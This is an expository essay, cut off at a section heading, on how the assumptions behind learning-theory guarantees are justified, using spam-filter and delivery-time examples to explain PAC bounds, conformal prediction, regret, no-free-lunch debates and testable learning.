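# How the assumptions of learning theory are justified: proof, testing and plausibility

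## What a learning guarantee says and what it assumes

Learning theory is the mathematical study of procedures that draw general rules from examples. Researchers ask how many examples such a procedure needs, how long it must run, and how often the resulting rule will be wrong on new cases. Their main results are guarantees, which are proved statements that a learner's error or loss stays below a bound whenever stated assumptions hold. The proof shows that the bound follows from the assumptions, but the claim that the assumptions fit a particular mailbox, hospital or language model needs separate justification.

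### A spam filter as a learning problem

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts incoming email into spam and legitimate mail. The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins with a crude design in which the program memorises every email that the user has labelled as spam. It makes no mistakes on the emails it has stored, but it misses any copy in which even one word has changed.

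An *example* here is a message together with its *label*, spam or legitimate. The theory assumes that messages arrive according to a probability *distribution* D, which determines how likely each kind of message is and which the learner never sees. A *loss function* scores how bad each prediction is; the simplest one gives 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The filter's *training error* is its share of mistakes on the labelled messages the company has collected, and its *true error* is the probability that it mislabels a new message from D. The company can compute the training error by counting mistakes, but it cares about the true error, which it cannot compute without knowing D. The true error can be much higher than the training error, which is called *overfitting*. *Understanding Machine Learning* constructs a memorising rule with a training error of zero and a true error of one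 half.

The textbook remedy is to choose a *hypothesis class* H, a set of candidate rules the learner must choose from, before looking at the data. This restriction is an *inductive bias* because it makes the learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. For the filter, suppose there are 20 suspicious words. Each rule in H has its own subset of these words and flags any message that contains at least one word in the subset. There are 2^20 subsets, so H contains 1,048,576 rules.

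### The PAC guarantee and its proof

The simplest guarantee needs two assumptions. *Realizability* means that some rule in H has a true error of zero. In the example, there must be some selection of the 20 words such that every spam message contains at least one selected word and no legitimate message contains any. The *i.i.d.* assumption (independent and identically distributed) means that every training example is drawn from D, unaffected by the other draws.

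Now choose a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable chance of failure δ. If the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ a learner that outputs a rule from H with no training mistakes has a true error of at most ε. The rule is "probably approximately correct", hence the name PAC. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why neither parameter can go to zero: the sample may be unrepresentative by bad luck, and some rare cases may never turn up in it.

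The proof takes five steps, and most of them use an assumption.

1. H contains a perfect rule, so at least one rule makes no training mistakes, and the learner outputs such a rule. This uses realizability, and it also takes for granted that the learner can find the rule.
2. Call a rule bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule labels one training message correctly with probability below 1 − ε. This holds because the training messages come from the same D that defines the true error.
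3. The probability that a bad rule labels all m messages correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Multiplying the probabilities requires independence.
4. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them gets through without a mistake is at most |H|e^(−εm). Here H has to be finite, and the company must have fixed it before seeing the data.
5. Requiring |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives the formula. This is algebra and assumes nothing.

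For |H| = 2^20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) about 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 369.4, so 370 labelled messages are enough. A 21st word would double the class but require only 14 more messages. Cutting the error rate to 1% with the original 20 words would take 1,847 messages.

The rule is easy to find in this class. The learner starts with all 20 words and crosses out each one that occurs in a legitimate training message. Under realizability, the words of the perfect rule never occur in those messages, so they stay on the list, and the list catches every spam message in the sample.

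The formula depends on the class only through the logarithm of its size, so it also applies to enormous classes. *Understanding Machine Learning* mentions the class of all rules that a C++ program of at most 10^9 bits can implement. With the same ε and δ, that class needs about 14 billion examples. With 1,000 examples, the formula bounds the error rate by roughly 693,000. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because it is correct but useless when no error rate can exceed 1.

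### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

Realizability is implausible for real mail. *Agnostic learning* drops this assumption and sets a weaker goal: the learner's true error should be at most ε above that of the best rule in H. If the best list of words misclassifies 12% of messages, an agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.05 allows an error of up to 17%. Agnostic learning also needs more data, because even a good rule may make mistakes on the training data. The learner therefore has to estimate error rates instead of discarding a rule at its first mistake. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives m ≥ (2/ε²)ln(2|H|/δ) for a finite class. For the spam filter, this comes to about 15,300 messages, compared with 370 under realizability.

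The independence assumption can also be weakened to exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines a sequence as *exchangeable* if every ordering of it is equally likely. If 1,000 stored messages are put in random order, they are exchangeable but not independent, because the first 999 determine the last. For infinite sequences, exchangeability is nearly the same as the i.i.d. assumption. Every such exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones, by de Finetti's theorem, and *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) treats the two assumptions as equivalent. Exchangeability is therefore a modest relaxation, and it still excludes a mailbox where this year's spam differs systematically from last year's.

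A bolder approach assumes nothing about where the data come from and measures the learner against a benchmark. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best strategy in a comparison set. *Online Learning* (2019), an introduction to this approach, compares the learner with the best single choice in hindsight and calls an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below. If a filter makes 600 mistakes on 10,000 messages and the best fixed word list would have made 550, the regret is 50. A filter with the same regret would have made 4,550 mistakes if the best list had made 4,500, so low regret does not guarantee few mistakes. Some such comparison is still unavoidable because, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out, nobody can say anything meaningful about the total loss itself without assumptions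 on the data.

### Six types of assumption

Learning guarantees differ a good deal in their mathematics, but their assumptions fall into six types.

Assumptions about *how the data are sampled* include independence, exchangeability and a distribution that stays the same. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, call independence "a rather strong assumption". They consider handwritten digits collected from many writers close enough to an independent sample. The labelled compounds used in drug discovery are not, because laboratory tests are expensive and chemists pick by hand the few compounds they label. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution in training and the one in use. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists email spam, healthcare and banking among the fields where changing data degrade a model.

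A guarantee may also assume that the model class contains the truth. The strong form of this assumption is called *realizability*. When no model in the class matches reality, which is called *misspecification*, an agnostic guarantee still holds but may be weak.

*Regularity of the data or the noise* matters because labels can be partly random. People who sort training mail by hand sometimes click the wrong button, and some pairs of classes overlap. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule is wrong for at least 40% of people of that height. Learning gets harder as such a probability approaches one half. Many theorems therefore assume that the noise is small, that losses are bounded, or that extreme values are as rare as under a bell curve.

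Some results assume *computational hardness*, meaning that no fast algorithm exists for some problem. Crossing out words is quick, but Servedio stresses that in richer classes a rule that fits the data may exist and be very hard to find. Theorems about what fast learners cannot do depend directly on hardness. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) build a class in which each rule contains the encoded solution to a logic puzzle with n variables. One informative example identifies the puzzle, so a learner with unlimited time can solve it and know the rule. A fast learner can collect on the order of n examples and read off the solution. No fast learner succeeds with only about log n examples if some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast randomised solving method. That condition is an unproved conjecture, so the theorem is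 a *conditional result*. Blanc and colleagues prove a sharper version using a stronger assumption, the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which such puzzles take exponential time even for randomised methods.

*How the training algorithm behaves* is a trivial matter for the word lists but a serious one for neural networks, which are trained by making millions of small adjustments to billions of numbers. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different solutions, some of which memorise while others generalise. The agenda also covers methods for rewarding AI behaviour that people cannot easily judge. If a proof about such a method describes an equilibrium between competing systems, its guarantee holds only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium.

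Finally, guarantees depend on *how the environment and human feedback behave*. Spammers see what the filter blocks and rewrite their messages. Users who never open the junk folder don't correct the mistakes in it, so the filter influences its own future labels. AISI lists similar problems for AI systems in general, including misspecified rewards, failing human oversight and adversaries who supply the worst possible input. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, the data change as the system improves.

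An application can fail in several of these ways at once. For example, a spammer's new trick changes the distribution and may also leave no good rule in the filter's class.

### A valid theorem and a true assumption

People who call a method "provably" reliable often conflate two questions. The first is whether the theorem is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. The second is whether those premises hold in the application.

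Computers can now settle much of the first question. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) translated a large part of the theory's toolkit into about 30,000 lines of Lean 4, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. The humans designed the proof strategies and an AI agent, Claude Code, filled in the details over some 500 hours of supervised work. They had to spell out assumptions that textbooks leave implicit. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) describes how Tassarotti and colleagues (2021) had earlier formalised the proof that a learner can find a cut-off point on a line. They had to prove that certain quantities have well-defined probabilities, which textbooks often take for granted. Some newer papers include machine-checked proofs when they are released. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) comes with Lean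 proofs of its main upper and lower bounds, and lists the one lemma imported for the lower bound as an explicit input.

So machine checking can produce a useful, complete list of premises, but it doesn't test whether anyone's mail satisfies them. The 370-message bound would still pass the checker even if every mailbox violated the i.i.d. assumption.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) argues that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and that the theory shows such an algorithm does well relative to the class it receives. This justifies the algorithm and explains why minimising training error is more sensible than maximising it, even though the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a universal learner that works from data alone. But the choice of class needs its own support. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's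 razor* (2023) describes the class as codifying prior knowledge about the particular problem, and a proof about the algorithm adds nothing to that knowledge.

Spam filters show what happens when nobody asks the second question. In *A review of spam email detection*, Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) built filters from two common ways of turning text into numbers and two common learning algorithms. They trained the filters on five email collections from 2000 to 2010 and applied them to mail from 2000 to 2018. The highest error rate was 48.81%, close to that of a coin toss. The review also mentions a filter published in 2020 with an accuracy of 98.70%, which its developers had tested on mail from 2000 to 2010. Both figures are compatible with every theorem above, because the theorems cover only mail from the training distribution.

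A false assumption removes some or all of the guarantee, but the learner may still succeed. Assumptions are seldom exactly true, and how badly one fails can matter more than whether it holds exactly. For example, suppose a filter has a true error of 5% on the old mail. If the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of labelled messages differ by at most 0.05, the filter's true error on the new mail is at most 10%.

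### Kinds of support

Most assumptions come with at least a *plausibility argument*, a reason to believe them that falls short of proof. Servedio defends the fixed distribution by noting that an animal which has learned what to eat on the savannah may find the lesson worthless in a rain forest. The requirement that labels follow some simple pattern has a similar defence: if fair coin tosses produced the labels, no learner could predict them. These arguments show why learning needs something like the assumption, which is weaker than showing that a given application satisfies it. Other support is available:

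- Theorems derive an assumption from weaker ones, or show that a guarantee can do without it.
- Statistical tests look for violations in the data at hand.
- Long-standing conjectures draw credibility from many failed attempts to refute them.
- Controlled experiments measure whether an assumption holds in systems that researchers train under known conditions.
- Observation of systems in use records how often the assumption fails where the failures matter.
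- Conceptual arguments give general reasons to expect a learnable world.
- Heuristic arguments estimate what is probably true where nobody has a proof.

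## What can be proved without assumptions about the data

One way to support an assumption is to show that a guarantee still holds without it. Theorists have done this for several assumptions about the data, including realizability, independence and the existence of a probability distribution that generates the data. The guarantee gets weaker each time, and some of the weaker guarantees are easy to mistake for the original.

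### Any distribution, but independent examples

An agnostic guarantee holds for every distribution D, even one under which the labels are nearly random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a compact version. Suppose a learner picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes from a finite class H, using n independent examples. On average over training samples, its true error exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most

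√(ln|H| / (2n)).

For the spam filter's 2^20 word lists, 2,773 messages are enough to bring this below 0.05. The earlier agnostic formula required about 15,300, partly because it limits the excess in 99% of samples instead of on average, and partly because its proof is cruder.

The proof deals with luck. Say that a rule is lucky by the amount its training error falls below its true error. Any single rule has zero luck on average, but a learner that picks the lowest training error will tend to pick lucky rules. For one rule and any positive number η, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of e^(ηn × luck) to e^(η²n/8). Adding this up over all rules multiplies the limit by |H|. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηn then shows that the luckiest rule in H has an average luck of at most

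ln|H|/(ηn) + η/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln|H|/n) minimizes this sum and gives the bound. The argument does not depend on the shape of D, but Hoeffding's inequality does need independent examples, so an agnostic guarantee still does not cover next year's spam.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces independence with exchangeability and works with any predictive model, however bad. Suppose a courier firm has a program that predicts delivery times, and the firm wants an interval around each prediction that contains the actual time in 90% of cases. The "split" method in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* has four steps:

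1. Train the program on one set of past deliveries.
2. Run it on 99 other past deliveries and record how many minutes each prediction was off.
3. Sort these 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 14 minutes.
4. For a new delivery, report the prediction plus or minus 14 minutes.

If the 99 deliveries and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is at most 14 minutes. With n past deliveries and a permitted miss rate α, the firm ranks the past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Eight past deliveries are too few for 90% coverage, because the formula gives position nine and the interval becomes infinite. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026)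 states the theorem for any "symmetric" score, meaning that the order of the data does not affect how unusual a case looks.

A poor program produces wide intervals, so the firm can see that it is poor. A less obvious weakness is that the 90% is an average over all deliveries. If nine deliveries in ten go to the city and their intervals are always right, the intervals for mountain villages can all be wrong and the guarantee still holds. Fixing this requires further assumptions. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), the only way to guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data's distribution is to include every possible answer.

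*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the coverage theorem to any joint distribution of the data, so coverage can be guaranteed even if the deliveries are not exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the firm can compute the interval without knowing the distribution. Otherwise it generally needs to know something about the distribution, and may be unable to compute the interval if it doesn't.

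A different method, quantile tracking, assumes no distribution and adjusts the interval after each delivery. Suppose that no prediction is ever off by more than 60 minutes. The firm adds 2.7 minutes to the margin after each miss and subtracts 0.3 after each success. The margin cannot rise above 62.7 minutes, because misses stop once it exceeds 60, or fall below −0.3, because every delivery counts as a miss once it is negative. Too many or too few misses would push the margin out of this range. After 10,000 deliveries, the share of misses is therefore within 0.21 percentage points of 10%, even if a malicious dispatcher chose the delivery times.

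This theorem is remarkable, but its guarantee is rather weak. A firm could also reach 90% coverage by answering "any time at all" nine times out of ten and giving an empty interval the tenth time. Quantile tracking can do something similar. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* reports that with a fixed step size, the chance of covering the next case keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1, even on i.i.d. data. Steps that shrink at a suitable rate prevent these swings if the scores settle down, but that is again an assumption about the data.

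### Exponential weights and regret

Online learning provides guarantees for decisions without assumptions about the data, as quantile tracking does for intervals. Suppose a company has N spam filters and must choose one for each incoming message. After each choice, it learns the loss, between 0 and 1, that every filter would have incurred. The messages may have been written by a spammer who knows the company's method.

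Copying the filter with the best record so far can fail badly. With two filters, the spammer can arrange on every message for the filter the company is about to copy to be wrong and the other to be right. After 10,000 messages the company has made 10,000 mistakes. The two filters have made 10,000 between them, so the better one has made at most 5,000. The same trick works against any deterministic way of choosing, so the company has to randomise.

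The exponential-weights algorithm does this as follows:

1. Give every filter a weight of 1.
2. For each message, draw a filter at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Once the losses are known, multiply each filter's weight by e^(−η × loss), and go on to the next message.

*Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) credits the algorithm to Littlestone and Warmuth, Vovk, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, who published it between 1989 and 1997. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls its small regret "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning". For T messages and η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most

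√(T ln N / 2).

To prove this, follow the total weight of all filters, which starts at N. It can't end below the weight of the best filter, which is e^(−ηL*) if that filter's total loss is L*. On the other hand, Hoeffding's inequality shows that each message multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the company's expected loss on that message. If these expected losses add up to L, the final total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Comparing the two limits and taking logarithms gives

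L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

This is the sum from the agnostic proof multiplied by the number of rounds, and the same choice of η minimises it.

With N = 100 and T = 10,000, ln N is about 4.605 and η about 0.061, so each mistake reduces a filter's weight by roughly 6%. The regret bound is √23,026, or about 152, so the company can expect at most 152 more mistakes than the best of its hundred filters, about 1.5 per hundred messages. A million filters would raise the bound only to 263. A company that doesn't know T in advance can let η shrink over time. *Online Learning with Many Experts* gives a bound of 4√(T ln N) for this method, or 858 here.

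The theorem assumes nothing about where the messages come from. Its probabilities come from the company's own random draws, and the spammer must not see a draw before writing the message. The losses must also be bounded, and the company must observe all of them.

Low regret still doesn't mean few mistakes, because regret is measured against the best filter in the comparison set. If the company used a hundred filters that look only at the length of a message, the guarantee would hold but the mail would be filtered badly. Adding filters increases regret only slightly, but someone still has to think of one that makes few mistakes.

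### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no algorithm can remove this dependence. In a simple version, suppose X is a finite set of inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner sees the labels of some but not all of them. Any algorithm that predicts the unseen labels from the seen ones has an average error of exactly one half on the unseen inputs, when all possible labelings of X are weighted equally.

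For a small case, describe each email by three yes/no features, such as whether it contains a link. This gives 8 possible inputs and 2^8 = 256 labelings. The learner sees the labels of 5 inputs and has to predict the other 3. Sort the 256 labelings into 32 groups of 8, so that all labelings in a group agree on the 5 seen inputs. Within a group the learner receives the same data every time and makes the same three predictions. The 8 labelings cover every combination of labels for the unseen inputs, so the mistakes come out like this:

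| Wrong predictions out of 3 | Labelings | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The errors add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the average error over the 8 labelings is one half. The average is the same in all 32 groups and for any three predictions, whether the algorithm extrapolates sensibly or predicts the opposite.

David Wolpert, who proved the best-known theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, researchers test several methods on data held back from training and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. On the sceptical reading of Wolpert's conclusion, this is no better justified than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that makes the most.

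The obvious objection is that the equal weights make the result unsurprising. If all 256 labelings are equally likely, the labels are fair coin tosses, so five of them carry no information about the next three, and no algorithm can predict them. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the theorems don't assume that all labelings are equally likely. They also hold if one averages over all *priors*, meaning all ways of distributing probability over the labelings, and saying that the real prior isn't uniform doesn't show which algorithm to use. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz answers that this only moves the uniform assumption from the labelings to the priors (Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*). The small case supports him, since an equally weighted average of all priors over the 256 labelings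 gives each labeling a probability of 1/256, which makes the labels fair coin tosses again.

Wolpert is nevertheless right that the critic must justify preferring a particular prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert must also justify his own weights. They rely instead on a weaker statement that needs no weights, which is that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. In the small case, one such situation is the labeling that contradicts all three of the learner's predictions. The learner gets everything wrong, and an algorithm that always outputs this labeling gets everything right. This shows that learning from data requires an inductive bias, but it doesn't show that all biases are equally good.

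### Justification relative to a model

On the model-relative view of Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the bias that every learning algorithm needs comes from the hypothesis class that the user supplies, and the agnostic bound justifies the algorithm relative to that class. Reversing the proof of the bound shows that a learner that picks the rule with the most training mistakes does almost as badly as the worst rule in the class. This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary method, which picks the rule with the fewest.

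Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how one method can be provably better when both have the same average error of one half. In the coin-tossing world, they argue, all the rules in the class predict about equally badly, so the two methods tie. With a million examples and a class of 2^20 rules, the agnostic bound is about 0.003, so the best and worst rules must both have expected errors within about 0.3 percentage points of 50%. Where the class contains a rule much better than its worst one, the ordinary method does better. The difference between seen and unseen inputs doesn't explain how a provably better method can have the same average error. With 40 yes/no features, equally likely inputs and a million examples, counting or ignoring the seen inputs changes the expected error by less than one in a million.

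The same reasoning covers cross-validation. In a simple version, a company trains m methods on half of its n examples and keeps the one that does best on the other half. The chosen method's expected error exceeds that of the best method by at most √(ln m / n), which is about 2.1 percentage points for 100 methods and 10,000 examples. The company can therefore use data to choose among its models, but someone must still decide which methods to include.

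Deep learning fits this account less well. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so its hypothesis class excludes very little. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that the effective bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find particularly simple solutions, though they concede that method and model are hard to separate here. *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?* (2024) looks for the missing support in facts about the particular domain. Its main example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task nearly as well by itself. This approach is reasonable, but it makes the justification depend on an empirical claim about networks.

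### Does this answer Hume?

In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies *induction*, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic alone can't justify it, because a world in which the future differs from the past involves no contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because an argument from past success already relies on induction. The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results related to the point about logic.

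Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the idea that machine learning needs one general assumption that the world is learnable. They follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing two claims. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that doesn't mean they all need the same one. A spam filter relies on certain words being typical of spam, and a courier's program relies on traffic patterns. People can examine such assumptions one at a time, which they can't do with "nature is uniform".

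This makes the problem more manageable without solving it. We trust the 20 suspicious words because they marked spam in the past, which is another induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that a regress threatens and that fully justifying a learned conclusion leads back to Hume's original problem. So their answer to the sceptical reading of the theorems succeeds, but on Hume's problem it shifts the need for justification to the choice of model. Sterkenburg has since examined that choice in two papers. In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) finds that designers have genuine epistemic reasons for their choices, but that acting on these reasons also involves other kinds of value judgment. A separate preprint by Sterkenburg (2025) offers a means-ends argument for preferring simple models.

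### Meta-induction

Schurz believes that the mathematics of regret can do more. He starts from Hans Reichenbach, who gave up on showing that induction will succeed and tried to show that no other method could do better. Reichenbach argued that induction works in an orderly world and that every method fails in a disorderly one. As Bakshi (2025) explains in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, this argument is flawed because a disorderly world might contain an oracle who knows the future.

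Schurz's remedy is to apply induction to methods instead of events. A *meta-inductivist* records the success of every method whose predictions are accessible and predicts a weighted average of their predictions. In the version Bakshi describes, a method's weight is the amount by which its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own, or zero if it is behind. If the loss is convex, the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the individual losses. In that case, on every possible sequence of events, the meta-inductivist's success rate falls short of the best accessible method's by an amount that shrinks towards zero, even if that method is an oracle.

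This proves that meta-induction is *optimal* in the long run, but not that it is *reliable*, because it fails when every accessible method fails. Schurz's second step is the empirical claim that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so meta-induction supports using it. He argues that this is no longer circular, because the theorem has already justified relying on track records.

Wolpert accepts the regret theorems but denies that they solve Hume's problem. The meta-inductivist is still wrong half the time when averaged over all sequences, like any other predictor. Both results can hold, as an example with coin tosses shows. If 100 methods guess 10,000 fair coin tosses at random, each will make 5,000 mistakes on average, and so will any algorithm that combines them. The luckiest method will typically make about 125 fewer, so the combined method has a regret of about 125, which is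 below the limit of 152. A regret bound compares methods on the same sequence, while the no-free-lunch theorems compare each method's average over all sequences. Wolpert says that, under conventional Bayesian decision theory, comparing methods on the same sequence gives no reason to prefer one. He also doubts that this comparison is relevant to science, where researchers consider few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation.

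Schurz replies that the uniform prior gives zero probability to all the infinite sequences on which meta-induction clearly beats inferior methods, and that these are the sequences on which intelligent prediction has a chance of success. Wolpert also constructs a prior under which cross-validation does worse than guessing and anti-cross-validation does better. Schurz grants the example but says that a meta-inductivist with access to anti-cross-validation's predictions would learn to follow them. Neither disputes the other's mathematics, but they disagree about whether a small worst-case shortfall is a reason to adopt a method. It seems a stronger reason for someone who has no probabilities to work with than for someone who already trusts a prior.

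The second step of Schurz's argument looks weaker. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, finds no convincing way to transfer the justification from meta-induction to ordinary induction. The transfer matters even more now that Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, tries to extend the approach from predictions to general laws. The first of two problems Bakshi raises is how to identify "ordinary induction" so that anyone can check its track record. Schurz and Paul Thorn borrow an answer from John Norton, who holds that which inferences are good in a domain depends on facts about that domain. Bakshi objects that the two theories conflict. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory this was a good inference because a principle of crystallography supported it, but it had no superior track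 record at the time, so meta-induction wouldn't have selected it.

Bakshi also raises the problem of methods that agree with ordinary induction up to today and depart from it at some later date. Their past record is identical to that of ordinary induction, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Schurz excludes these methods from the pool because they are more complex, but Bakshi points out that expecting simple methods to predict better is itself an inductive assumption. A defender could instead admit one such method for each possible date. Only one of them would depart from induction tomorrow, so the average would hardly change. But a pool with a thousand methods that all depart tomorrow would reverse the prediction, and those methods would have the same past success. The choice of methods for the pool therefore needs its own justification, as the choice of hypothesis class did.

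## Testing an assumption on the data at hand

To rely on any of the guarantees so far, users have to justify something, such as a hypothesis class or a pool of methods. Assumptions about the data seem easier to justify, because users can test them on the data they have. How well this works depends on what the test has to establish.

### Why no test can confirm a Gaussian

Many fast learning algorithms have guarantees only for Gaussian inputs, which follow a bell curve in every direction. No finite number of examples is enough to confirm that the data come from a distribution close to a Gaussian in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

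Suppose we draw a trillion points from a Gaussian, store them, and then generate each example by picking a stored point at random. A user who draws 1,000 examples from the store has about one chance in two million of seeing any point twice. Without a repeat, the examples have the same distribution as 1,000 draws from the Gaussian, so a test that accepts Gaussian data will accept these too. Yet the total variation distance between the Gaussian and the distribution over stored points is 1, the largest possible, because the stored points have probability 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The same argument works for a user with more data if the store is larger.

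Confirming that all combinations of d yes/no features are equally likely is possible but impractical, because it takes on the order of 2^(d/2) examples, or about 10^15 for 100 features.

### Testable learning

A learner may do perfectly well on the stored points, even though they are as far from a Gaussian as possible. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, therefore gave up on confirming the distribution and asked only whether the learner's output can be trusted. They pair an agnostic learner with a tester that looks at the data and accepts or rejects. The pair must satisfy two conditions:

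- *Composability*: whatever distribution the labelled examples come from, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner still outputs a rule whose error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by more than ε.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

Composability rules out a tester that always accepts, and completeness rules out one that always rejects. Neither condition requires accepted data to be Gaussian, so the tester only has to check the Gaussian properties that the learner's proof uses.

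Rubinfeld and Vasilyan explain why measuring the learned rule's error on fresh data can't replace testing the assumption. The measurement shows how good the rule is, but not whether the learner should have found a better one. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the rule is wrong on 25% of fresh examples. Perhaps the data are Gaussian and the best rule in the class is wrong on 24%, in which case the tester should accept. Or perhaps the class contains a nearly perfect rule that the learner missed because the data aren't Gaussian. The error rate is the same in both cases.

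### Halfspaces, step by step

A *halfspace* is a rule that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold, which divides the input space along a flat boundary. The standard agnostic learner for Gaussian inputs fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels. This works if some such polynomial approximates the best halfspace well. The approximation is poor close to the boundary, because a polynomial can't jump from "no" to "yes" as the halfspace does, and far away from it, because polynomials eventually grow without bound. With Gaussian inputs this does little harm, since few points lie in any thin strip around the boundary and hardly any lie very far out.

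Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that both facts follow from the distribution's low-order *moments*, which are averages of products of features. For a standard Gaussian, the average of x₁² is 1, the average of x₁⁴ is 3, and any product containing an odd power averages 0. Their tester has four steps:

1. Check that each feature rarely takes extreme values, and reject if one does so too often.
2. Draw fresh examples and discard those with extreme values.
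3. Compute the average of every product of features up to a certain degree, and reject if any average is too far from its Gaussian value.
4. Otherwise, accept.

The tester does not use the labels. A large enough set of points drawn from a Gaussian passes the test, as it should, because a polynomial can approximate every halfspace on those points too.

The learner alone takes time d^Õ(1/ε²) for d features, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The original tester and learner together take d^Õ(1/ε⁴), and later work reduced this to d^Õ(1/ε²), so testing adds little to the running time. Decades of research up to 2022 had produced no agnostic learner for halfspaces that works without any assumption on the inputs and avoids time exponential in d. But these running times are only of theoretical interest. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100 before any hidden factors, so 20 features would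 require about 10^130 steps.

The same idea applies beyond halfspaces. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) compare two distributions only on a fixed family of yes/no rules. Suppose a hospital records 100 yes/no features of its patients and wants to know whether all combinations are equally likely. For each possible list of features, it considers the rule that flags patients with at least one feature on the list, which gives 2^100 rules. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 60,000 patients are enough to detect, with 99% confidence, whether any rule flags a share of patients more than 5 percentage points away from the share expected if all combinations were equally likely. The general test in total variation distance would need more than 10^15 patients. The test on the smaller sample could still be slow, because nobody can check 2^100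 rules one at a time.

### When testing costs much more than learning

*Convex* sets, which are regions without dents or holes, are a less favourable case than halfspaces. A rule in this class labels points inside the region "yes" and points outside it "no". For Gaussian inputs, a known agnostic learner takes time d^Õ(√d/ε⁴). Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that every tester-learner pair for this class needs time exponential in d, which is far more when d is large.

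The proof again uses a store of Gaussian points. In high dimensions, a small fraction of these points can be removed so that no remaining point lies in the region spanned by the others. Each remaining point is then labeled by a coin toss, and the convex set is the region spanned by the points that came up heads. Of the remaining points, this set contains exactly those labeled heads, so it labels them all correctly. But a learner that has seen only a small part of the store can't predict the other labels any better than chance, because the tosses are independent. The tester has to accept because it can't distinguish the store from a true Gaussian, so the pair fails composability.

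This result is surprising because low-degree polynomials approximate both convex sets and halfspaces well under a true Gaussian distribution. Only for halfspaces does the approximation remain good on every distribution whose moments roughly match the Gaussian's. A proof that a learner works on Gaussian inputs therefore doesn't guarantee an efficient way to check whether the proof applies to the data.

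### Testing assumptions about noise

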